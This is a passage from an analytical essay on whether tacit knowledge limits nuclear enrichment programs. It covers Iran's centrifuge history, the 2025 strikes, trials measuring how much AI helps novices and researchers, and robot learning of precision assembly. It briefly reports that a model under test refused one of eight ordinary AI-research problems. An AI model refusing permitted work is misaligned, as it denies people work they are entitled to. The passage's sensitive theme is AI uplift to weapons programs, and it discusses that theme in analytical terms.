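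Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have been of net benefit to Iran. Skeptics also point to the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which the Cato Institute puts at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013. That growth shows the attack did not cripple the program, but it does not rule out a delay, because a stockpile keeps growing even when production slows. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. It may have been dealing with damage from Stuxnet or removing the software.

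If Stuxnet did destroy the thousand machines, Iran's long experience of breakage probably helped it recover. The plant already replaced machines every day, so it had the spare centrifuges and trained workers to deal with a few months of unusually heavy breakage. But in August 2010, six cascades in the damaged unit were still out of service.

Output data cannot show how much each cause contributed, because all of them reduce the same total. Low output could even reflect good judgment, since operators may accept it to break fewer machines. Albright and Walrond wrote that the available data were "too general to determine the actual situation". Better uranium accounting would not have solved this, because an investigator would need a history of each failed machine, including who made its parts, how long it had run and what the operators were doing when it crashed. Iran may have such records,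 but it has not published them.

Even those records might not show what percentage of the breakage each cause accounts for. If an operator's mistake crashes an IR-1 but would not have crashed a more robust centrifuge, the crash required both the mistake and the fragile design, so no specific share of it can be attributed to missing skill.

Iran still produced a lot of enriched uranium with these machines. Albright and Walrond thought most people would call the plant a commercial failure, but noted that it could make uranium for weapons. A government that wants a bomb can make up for poor performance by building more centrifuges.

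### Better machines and a thinner record

In 2009, Iran began testing two better machines, the IR-2m and IR-4, which it had adapted from the second set of Pakistani drawings. It later developed several more models of its own. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers allowed Iran to enrich only with IR-1s, although research on the others continued. After the United States withdrew, Iran started using the newer machines for production as well.

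Iran Watch counted about 10,800 advanced centrifuges and 7,260 IR-1s in production by May 2025. A year earlier, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated Iran's operating capacity at about 19,000 SWU a year, compared with roughly 3,500 in the spring of 2010, assuming about 3,900 machines at 0.9 SWU each.

This is good evidence that Iran had learned to make and install centrifuges in large numbers, but it is less certain how well Iran ran them. Iran Watch estimates that an IR-2m or IR-4 produces 4 to 5 SWU a year, based on the Pakistani machine they descend from rather than on measured output. Early estimates for the IR-1 also relied on its presumed ancestors, and they were several times too high. Iran initially claimed 2 to 3 SWU for the IR-1.

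Iran stopped IAEA inspections of its centrifuge factories in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) says it has permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran has made and how many it now has. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared plants, but not any that Iran might have put elsewhere.

### The attacks of 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Israel killed a number of Iran's scientists. The attacks tested an important part of the tacit-knowledge argument, because they removed machines, buildings and some experts from a program that had had decades to train people. If only a few people had the skill, or if it depended on a working plant, Iran should struggle to start again even with its documents intact.

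The attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 of them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* says only that the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 operating machines, and that some of the nearly 4,000 idle ones may be salvageable. The strikes also hit factories where Iran made and assembled centrifuges.

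The European Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Israel killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists. It expects the killings to disrupt research and make it harder to recruit and train successors, but thinks Iran has probably trained many other scientists. A program that had installed some 22,000 centrifuges must have employed many technicians, who would have much of the practical skill. Killing senior scientists would do less harm to the centrifuge program than to a small weapon-design team, where a few people may hold most of the experience.

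Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that Iran still had the knowledge and industrial ability to rebuild, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*. IANS's *Strikes hit Iran but nuclear risks remain* reported that he told the same program that Iran knew how to make its most advanced centrifuges and that "You cannot unlearn what you've learned". Iran's delegation to the agency made a similar claim in September, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026).

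All of them have reasons to say so. Iran wants its enemies to think that further attacks are pointless, and Grossi was arguing for negotiations and the return of his inspectors. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence for the US, which carried out some of the 2025 strikes, stressed instead that the strikes had "obliterated" the program and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its enrichment capability.

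Grossi's remark is also too strong as a general rule, since NNSA did lose the know-how to make Fogbank, but that loss took decades. Iran's operators have been without their main plants for about a year and a half, and most of them are presumably still alive and of working age. When they start again, they will probably be slower than before but still more capable than they were in 2006.

Iran had not visibly rebuilt by early 2026, but this is weak evidence about its skill, because a government that expects more bombing has good reason to wait or to build in secret. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war that began on February 28, 2026 also hit nuclear facilities. Better evidence would be how long Iran takes to get a new cascade running as well as its old ones did, which outsiders could measure only with inspectors on site.

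Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the facilities bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA's main worry is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

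## Experiments with AI as an adviser and planner of experiments

Pakistan's engineers had centrifuge drawings that lacked key specifications and didn't explain the designers' choices. A government in that position today could ask a language model for help. The model might supply background missing from the drawings, such as a fact published elsewhere. It might diagnose failures, as Iran's engineers did when they traced unbalanced rotors to handling with bare hands. It might also advise on what to try next, including whether to attempt the design at all, which seems to be the decision Pakistan got most wrong. The model could provide only words or pictures, so people would still have to do the work by hand.

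### Reading an incomplete design

In 2025 the VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, brought developers together with nuclear security experts. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that the participants worried most about models drawing conclusions from more public documents than a person could read, and perhaps "filling in" redactions. Some doubted that the newest models added much, since older software can also sift large datasets. The discussion was about the security of civil nuclear plants, on which regulators publish a great deal, whereas centrifuge designers publish very little, so a model would have less to work from.

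Whether a model could fill in a detail missing from a centrifuge drawing depends on why it is missing. If the designer left it out because any engineer would know it, a model trained on engineering texts can probably supply it. If it follows from the rest of the design, the model may be able to calculate it. But if one workshop found the detail by trial and error and nothing else in the drawing implies it, the model can only guess, and engineers have to build something to test the guess. A confident wrong guess could be worse than a gap, because engineers may not realize that they still have something to learn.

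In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) argue that today's AI tools can directly affect a part of weapons work only after someone has turned it into data that computers can process or automated it with machines that AI can improve. On this view, an AI adviser cannot draw on skill that nobody has recorded.

The disagreement is about how much skill cannot be written down. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, by SecureBio, a group that tests what AI can do in biology, argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to write down what they know. If engineers do too, much of the knowledge they call tacit is what Collins would call relational, though a new program would still have no experts to ask.

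### Why the public evidence comes from biology

The most direct test would compare the progress of engineers given an incomplete centrifuge design and an AI adviser with that of engineers given only the design. No government is likely to publish such a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains that much of the important information about nuclear security is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for companies to design evaluations or decide what level of ability is dangerous. Without this information, a company cannot easily write a realistic question or tell whether its model answered correctly. A weapons laboratory could do both, but publishing the results would show outsiders which answers to trust.

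The Forum avoided the problem by leaving out weapons development and considering only the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. It reasoned that access to material, more than knowledge, is the main obstacle for a malicious actor. This makes sense for terrorists, who would have to steal their uranium. But a government with centrifuges enriches its own, so knowing how to run them helps it get the material. The industry's argument for worrying less about nuclear knowledge therefore doesn't apply to enrichment.

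The possible safeguards the Forum lists include removing some information from models and adding classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. It also links to work on nuclear safeguards that Anthropic published in 2025. The Forum considers it an open question how well filtering training data works. Its experts also found it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, which makes it harder to decide what safeguards in this field should block. This is probably true of centrifuges too, since much of the engineering is ordinary industrial knowledge.

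Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, worked with OpenAI on a public test of AI in which nonexperts handled bacteria in a biology laboratory. Los Alamos presents the collaboration as a step towards safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason for starting with biology that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas in biology the materials are common and skill is one of the main barriers.

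### Novices in the laboratory

"Uplift" is the usual term for how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1, a model released in 2024. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

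Chance could easily explain this difference. With four successes among ten people, and no effect of AI, the probability that at least three of the four would fall in the AI group is

(10 × 5 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, although its account of the second attempts implies two.

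In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave them goals, safety training and a full laboratory, but no protocols. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks.

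| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot: finished on first attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Active Site trial: completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Active Site trial: grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When they later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they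 estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The AI group also got further through the work. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. One would expect this if the models mainly supplied background knowledge. A novice can learn from a chatbot which reagents to look for and still fail at the lab work.

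The results of the group without AI are just as relevant to the tacit-knowledge argument. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it without a mentor, which surprised the researchers. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Videos of someone doing the work may convey much of what people usually learn in person. A new centrifuge program would find plenty of videos about general workshop skills, but presumably none of experienced technicians assembling its machine.

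### Wrong advice and missing skill

Before the trial, there was good reason to expect a larger benefit from AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found large benefits for novices in computer-based tests. Novices with language models beat those without on seven of eight sets of questions and tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

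One explanation is that laboratory work demands skill that text cannot provide. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared the AI group's conversations with their laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection, which requires only analysis. The original study counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle.

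But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on step from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). They say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find greater uplift.

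This weakens the trial as evidence for tacit knowledge, since better software could prevent some of the failures. It wouldn't prevent all of them, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Some may have received other bad advice, but others probably lacked skill at the bench. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case 41% overstates how well the average novice would do.

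A novice often cannot tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more generally that AI does not replace expertise, because users without knowledge of their own cannot judge what it tells them.

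She adds that even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. A Soviet biological weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, received samples and extensive protocols for an anthrax weapon developed in Russia, but took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work with them, and adapting the process then took another three years. An AI adviser might have shortened those three years by suggesting what to change, but it could not have replaced all the testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also holds that some of a team's knowledge is not held by any single member, so no one could have given it to the AI.

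### Diagnosing failures

On written questions, AI is now better at troubleshooting experiments than most specialists. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22%, novices helped by language models 28%, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61%.

These questions already include the relevant observations, and making those observations is a large part of the work. If Iran's engineers had sent a model their crash reports, it could have suggested contamination as one of many possible causes, but someone would still have had to watch the assemblers and notice their hands. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a more realistic test, with 100 routine tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that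 ordinary laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on published figures may miss.

AI might be better at diagnosing problems in centrifuge plants than in biology laboratories, because instruments can record much of what a spinning machine does. An AI system could compare thousands of these records and find patterns that people miss. But a new program has few machines and little history, so it would have few records to compare.

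### Choosing the next experiment

Experienced researchers are valuable partly because they waste fewer experiments. Like the judgment of weapons designers, this skill comes from seeing the results of many experiments, and people find it hard to explain. Anthropic used the preferences of experienced researchers to build a set of 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Researchers evidently share a sense of which proposals are promising, but nobody has written a rule that settles every case.

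*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgment by its results on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The AI system under test only designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes. A second system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding system without AI advice, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

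Every attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. The main measure is

*m* = *C*(expert) / *C*(model)

where *C* is the computing time each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, *m* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted only seven of the eight problems because it refused one, but comparing everyone on those seven gives almost the same result. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

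This is strong evidence that machines can acquire experimental judgment. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. ChatGPT o1, which the Los Alamos volunteers used, scored 0.07, so the laboratory trials tested models with far weaker judgment than current ones.

The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The efficiency figure is probably more relevant to a centrifuge program, which needs to reach a known standard cheaply, not set a record. Such a program would also need little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component, but the human experts produced none either.

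The models were weak at checking whether an improvement was real or due to chance, which would matter in a workshop. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An engineer who changes a part and sees the next rotor survive has to decide whether the change helped, since the rotor might have survived without it.

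### Cheap trials and slow ones

Software experiments are unusually easy to learn from. In *TasteVal*, scoring a result typically took under ten minutes, and the score was clear and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the model, because the expert standard came from the easier version, with the scoring method visible.

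Zitnik (2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and biology in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Computers can check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem at almost no cost, so an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In a biology laboratory, each test is slow and expensive, and only partly answers the question.

AI does much worse when it has to choose a physical experiment from untidy records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from biology laboratories, using the evidence that existed at the time. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Opus 5.5 40.5%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% for identifying what something was but only 21% for choosing, committing or ranking. None of the agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

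Gamow Labs, which produced *LabBench*, sells this kind of data and so benefits from showing a weakness in AI models. *LabBench* reports no scores for human experts on the same tasks, and a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the best one. Still, the contrast with *TasteVal* is striking because Opus 5.5 was tested in both. The tests cover different subjects, and *TasteVal* also let the model learn from dozens of hours of its own experiments, while *LabBench* required only one decision.

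Reilly and colleagues also took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each. One hint was to start with whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied it. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in all five. The model apparently had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it without a hint, which an experienced colleague could have given. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the answers, and a program without such a colleague would not know which hint to give.

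AI does well when it can run many physical experiments. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory over six months and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials, so the model deserves only part of the credit. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Scientists carried out each proposal by hand and reported back, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). They had the skill to carry out the model's suggestions, which the novices in the Active Site trial often lacked.

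### From biology and software to precision engineering

Centrifuge development falls somewhere between these cases. A crash is a clearer result than many in biology, and engineers see it sooner than biologists who wait days for cells to grow. But each crash destroys a machine, so a new program can't run 36,000 trials in six months.

When trials are expensive, choosing them well matters more, and reasoning costs little by comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments and estimated that this made it 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain. They also found that models' predictions of experimental results were about halfway between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. A model that can predict a centrifuge failure can save the rotor, but it has to know enough about the machine, and most of the relevant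 data is secret.

The biology trials may understate what AI could do for a government, because its staff would be trained engineers who can recognize bad advice and carry out good advice. But the trials may also overstate it, because centrifuge engineering lacks biology's vast public literature. The staff's training seems to matter more for a simple machine, which small teams have built from published reports, and the lack of literature more for an advanced one.

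Better choices also save only the time that goes into badly chosen experiments. If a share *s* of a project's time *T* goes into trials, and better choices make those trials *m* times as efficient, the project takes

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*m*)

The independent programs Kemp studied took 25 months on average to develop a basic centrifuge. If trials took up half of that time and an AI adviser shortened them by the *TasteVal* factor of 2.3, the project would take about 18 months, though nobody has shown that the factor applies to centrifuge trials. Even if the adviser made every trial unnecessary, designing, machining and assembly would still take 12.5 months.

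## Experiments in which robots learn precise manual tasks

Robots that could learn to make and assemble parts might take over some of the work that people must still do when an AI advises them. They would also weaken the newest claim in the tacit-knowledge argument, that machines cannot acquire the skill much more easily than people can.

The public experiments use ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes, computer parts and metal pegs. Industry still typically relies on control programs that engineers write by hand, which do not carry over easily to parts of a different shape (Hansen, Akinola and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*). In the newer approach, people specify the goal and the robot learns the movements.

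### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) compares a training method called Recap to how a person would learn to assemble boxes. The person would watch someone do it, then try it while a teacher corrected mistakes, and then practice alone. Recap trains a robot in the same three stages.

In the first stage, people steer the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A neural network called a vision-language-action model then learns to predict which movement a person would make next, given the images and a written instruction. In π*0.6, the technical paper on the method, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a network that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

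According to Physical Intelligence, imitation alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but very rarely gets it to succeed every time. Imitation falls short because small errors compound. If the gripper lands slightly off target, the robot is in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover and is likely to make a bigger mistake.

The second stage addresses this with corrections. The robot works on its own until something goes wrong, and then a person takes over and shows it how to recover, so the examples come from situations the robot itself gets into. But people do not always step in at the right moment, and they can do little about subtle faults such as slowness.

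In the third stage, the robot learns from its own scored attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. Each attempt loses one point for every time step it takes, and a failed attempt loses a large number of extra points at the end. A second network learns to predict the score still to come from any given moment. If *V* is that prediction and *r* is the score at each step, the value of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is

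*A* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

where *n* = *N*. Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, so *V*(before) is −100. Fifty steps later it predicts that only 30 remain. Then *A* = −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot did better than expected. If 70 steps still remained, *A* would be −20.

The computer uses these values to label every movement as good or bad, and counts all human corrections as good. It then retrains the first network on all the data, including the mistakes, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, its operators set the label to "good".

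The second network is needed because the effects of a mistake often appear only later. A robot making espresso may struggle to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A score for the whole attempt would not show which movement was at fault, but the predicted score should drop when the robot grips the holder badly. Researchers call the problem of identifying the movement at fault credit assignment.

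To train a robot to assemble boxes, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. The robot's hourly output fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second. By the end, the robot folded and labeled boxes within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. In a narrower test, the team used two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, to train a robot not to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing down. It then succeeded 97% of the time.

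People still had to judge the attempts, step in when necessary and set up the next one. Training also took about 1,900 attempts, while most people could presumably fold a cardboard box reliably after a few dozen. But nobody had to put the skill into words. As in Polanyi's account of teaching, the instructor supplied examples and corrections, and the learner had to work out the rest by trying.

### Fitting parts together

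Precise parts require more careful handling than a cardboard box. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but much harder to line up quickly with a tiny screw. The company reports that a few hours of data from practice can make robots faster at such precise tasks.

In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to install computer components. Two movements can look identical on camera even though one slides a card into its slot and the other jams it. Their system therefore predicts the force each movement will produce at the robot's wrist, and learns from earlier attempts which combinations of movement and force succeed.

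The robot succeeded in 82 of 100 trials, 20 on each of five tasks. Its success rate was 95% for memory modules and disks, 85% for processors and graphics cards, but only 50% for closing the lever on a processor socket. The best competing system, an imitation of Recap built on an older model, averaged 15%. Deng and colleagues set up the competing systems themselves, so the margin may overstate their own system's advantage, but the pattern of failures is informative. All the systems were fairly good at picking parts up, but the weaker ones failed once the parts touched.

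Adding force readings alone did not help one of the competing systems, whose average success rate was 10% without them and 9% with them. The new system averaged 16% before it had learned from the results of its own attempts, 38% afterwards, and 82% once it had also practiced on the particular part. When the team gave it an unfamiliar memory module, with ten demonstrations and three hours of training, it succeeded 45% of the time. Much of its skill was evidently specific to the parts it had practiced on.

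*From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an even tighter fit, in which a robot had to pick up a metal peg and put it into a hole only 0.05 mm wider, less than the thickness of a typical human hair. A robot trained only by imitation failed all 75 trials. With about half an hour of practice under human supervision, and fingertip sensors to help judge its attempts, the robot succeeded in 50 of 75.

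The results depended heavily on shape, from 14 successes in 15 trials for triangular pegs to 7 in 15 for round ones. The fit also mattered: imitation alone succeeded in 57 of 75 trials when the gap was 1.5 mm, but in only 18 when it was 0.25 mm. So demonstrations can teach a robot roughly what to do, but tight fits also take practice. Polanyi would have predicted something similar for a human pupil, although the robot needed far less time than most people need to learn a trade.

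The highest success rate on real robots comes from Humanoid, a company that sells them. Its paper *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that about four days of robot time spent practicing raised a two-armed robot's success rate at lifting totes (plastic warehouse crates) from 77.6% to 98.9%. The robot also moved more than twice as many totes per hour. Humanoid does not say how many trials the success rate is based on, and lifting totes requires far less precision than inserting pegs.

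Humanoid ran about 10% of attempts with the original network to check whether conditions had changed. In one case the robot's average score rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 during training, but the original network's score rose just as much, because something in the surroundings had made the task easier. Without the comparison, the company would have credited the training. The AI models in *TasteVal* were weak at this kind of check.

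### Learning in simulation

Robots can avoid much of this wear and tear by practicing in a computer simulation first. Applying a skill learned in simulation to a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. The simulator calculates how the robot and the parts would move and push against each other, and it can run many copies of the task at once. It also records the exact position of every object, so it can score every small movement, which is hard to do in a real workshop.

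In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) ran 128 simulated robots in parallel and completed 25 million time steps in a day. One real robot working nonstop at their rate of 15 actions a second would need about 19 days to take as many steps.

No simulation matches reality exactly. Friction may differ, a camera may be slightly out of place, or the gripper may hold a part at an unexpected angle. A robot that has learned to rely on the simulator's exact values can fail when the real ones differ. Weapons designers had a similar problem with their codes, which they trusted only after comparing them with nuclear tests.

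A common remedy is to vary the simulation at random, so that the robot has to learn movements that work under many conditions. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the friction, the stiffness of the robot's movements and the errors in its measurements. In some attempts they switched off its sense of force. The robot tended to push pegs downward too early, so they also changed the scoring so that pushing scored much higher once the peg was lined up with the hole.

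They then ran the trained networks on a real robot without further training. One network, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 152 of 160 trials (95%) across eight real tasks it had not been trained on. These included plugging in a USB connector, meshing gears and joining three types of electric-vehicle connector. With a separate network for each shape of hole, the system also completed all 20 tasks on a public benchmark that uses standard pegs and boards.

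The same laboratory produced the study in which real practice reached 67%, so the two studies can be roughly compared. The simulation-trained robot did better, succeeding in 75 of 80 trials with an even smaller gap of 0.02 mm. But its task was easier, because it started with the peg already in its gripper and someone had guided its arm by hand beforehand to record where the hole was. Meng and colleagues' robot had to pick up each peg itself, and every slight difference in grip made the insertion harder.

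*SPARR* combines both kinds of practice. The robot first uses its simulated training to make some successful attempts in the real world. A second network then learns to add a small correction to each movement:

real movement = movement learned in simulation + learned correction

Guo and colleagues tried this on ten assembly tasks, with 20 trials each. The original networks succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation, but apparently averaged only about 70% on the real robot, judging by the improvement the team reports. After the robot practiced each task for half an hour with nobody supervising, it succeeded 95 to 100% of the time on every task. The team describes 95% as the minimum industry typically requires.

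Guo and colleagues chose these ten tasks from a set of 100, and the selection was favorable because simulated training had worked almost perfectly on all ten. If the simulated skill hardly ever works on the real robot, the method's small correction cannot fix it. The robot also needs an automatic way to tell whether it has succeeded. On one additional task, inserting a thin round peg, it succeeded only 80% of the time because its cameras could barely see the hole.

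The robot in *InsertAnything* needed no physical practice, and the one in *SPARR* needed half an hour. Both are far less than the years that an apprentice spends in a workshop, though an apprentice learns much more than how to put one part into another. The claim that machines cannot learn manual skill without long practice now looks wrong, at least for this type of task.

But both teams simulated contact between hard objects, which engineers understand well, and even this takes preparation. Hansen and colleagues limited their study to 100 pairs of parts because preparing parts for simulation is still slow, tedious work for people. They trained one network on 90 of the pairs, and it assembled the other ten only 56% of the time, even in simulation. They also warn that contact between parts is hard to simulate faithfully. Humanoid gives a similar reason for doing its final training on real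 robots, although its simulated robots now routinely reach 100% success.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most of these success rates are for a single short task.

| Study | Task on a real robot | Trials | Success | Where the robot practiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Folding and labeling boxes | Not stated | About 90% | Real world |
| Deng and colleagues | Five computer-assembly tasks | 100 | 82% | Real world |
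| Meng and colleagues | Pegs with a 0.05 mm gap | 75 | 67% | Real world |
| Humanoid | Lifting totes | Not stated | 98.9% | Real world |
| Ma and colleagues | Eight unfamiliar insertion tasks | 160 | 95% | Simulation only |
| Guo and colleagues | Ten two-part assemblies | 200 | 95–100% on each | Simulation, then half an hour in the real world |

A complete product takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

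*P* = *pⁿ*

For a job with 20 steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Success for the whole job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

So a robot that meets the 95% standard at every step would still spoil nearly two jobs in three. To finish 95% of jobs, it would need about 99.7% success at each step. This helps explain why Humanoid is aiming for 99.9%. To get there from 98.9%, it must eliminate ten of every eleven remaining failures. The company believes more robot time will be enough, because its real robots have so far improved along the same curve as its simulated ones. That is encouraging, but the last failures may well have rarer causes that the simulator does not include.

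The formula can underestimate how often a complete task succeeds, because real steps are not equally difficult and failures may cluster in the same attempts. In Deng and colleagues' trials, each complete task succeeded as often as its least reliable reported step, so the other steps did not lower the success rate further.

More importantly, the formula assumes that the robot gets only one attempt at each step. If it notices a failure and can try once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability

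1 − (1 − *p*)²

If a robot succeeds on 95% of attempts and can try each step twice, it completes each step 99.75% of the time, and a 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. Humanoid's robots benefit from second attempts when they move steel rings from a bin to a conveyor. After training, they picked up a ring on only 67% of attempts, but a miss delayed them by just a few seconds. A second attempt helps only if the robot can tell that the first one failed, and if the failure did no damage.

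High reliability is also hard to prove. When a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Even 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate as low as 83%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a team would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Humanoid's tote-lifting robot could complete that many trials in 11 hours, but if each trial used up an expensive part, the test might cost more than the skill is worth.

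A weapons program might not need this proof. Iran kept enriching uranium with machines that broke constantly, and a government could likewise accept a robot that spoiled much of its work. The failures would cost less if an inspection caught the bad work before anyone used it.

### When practice works

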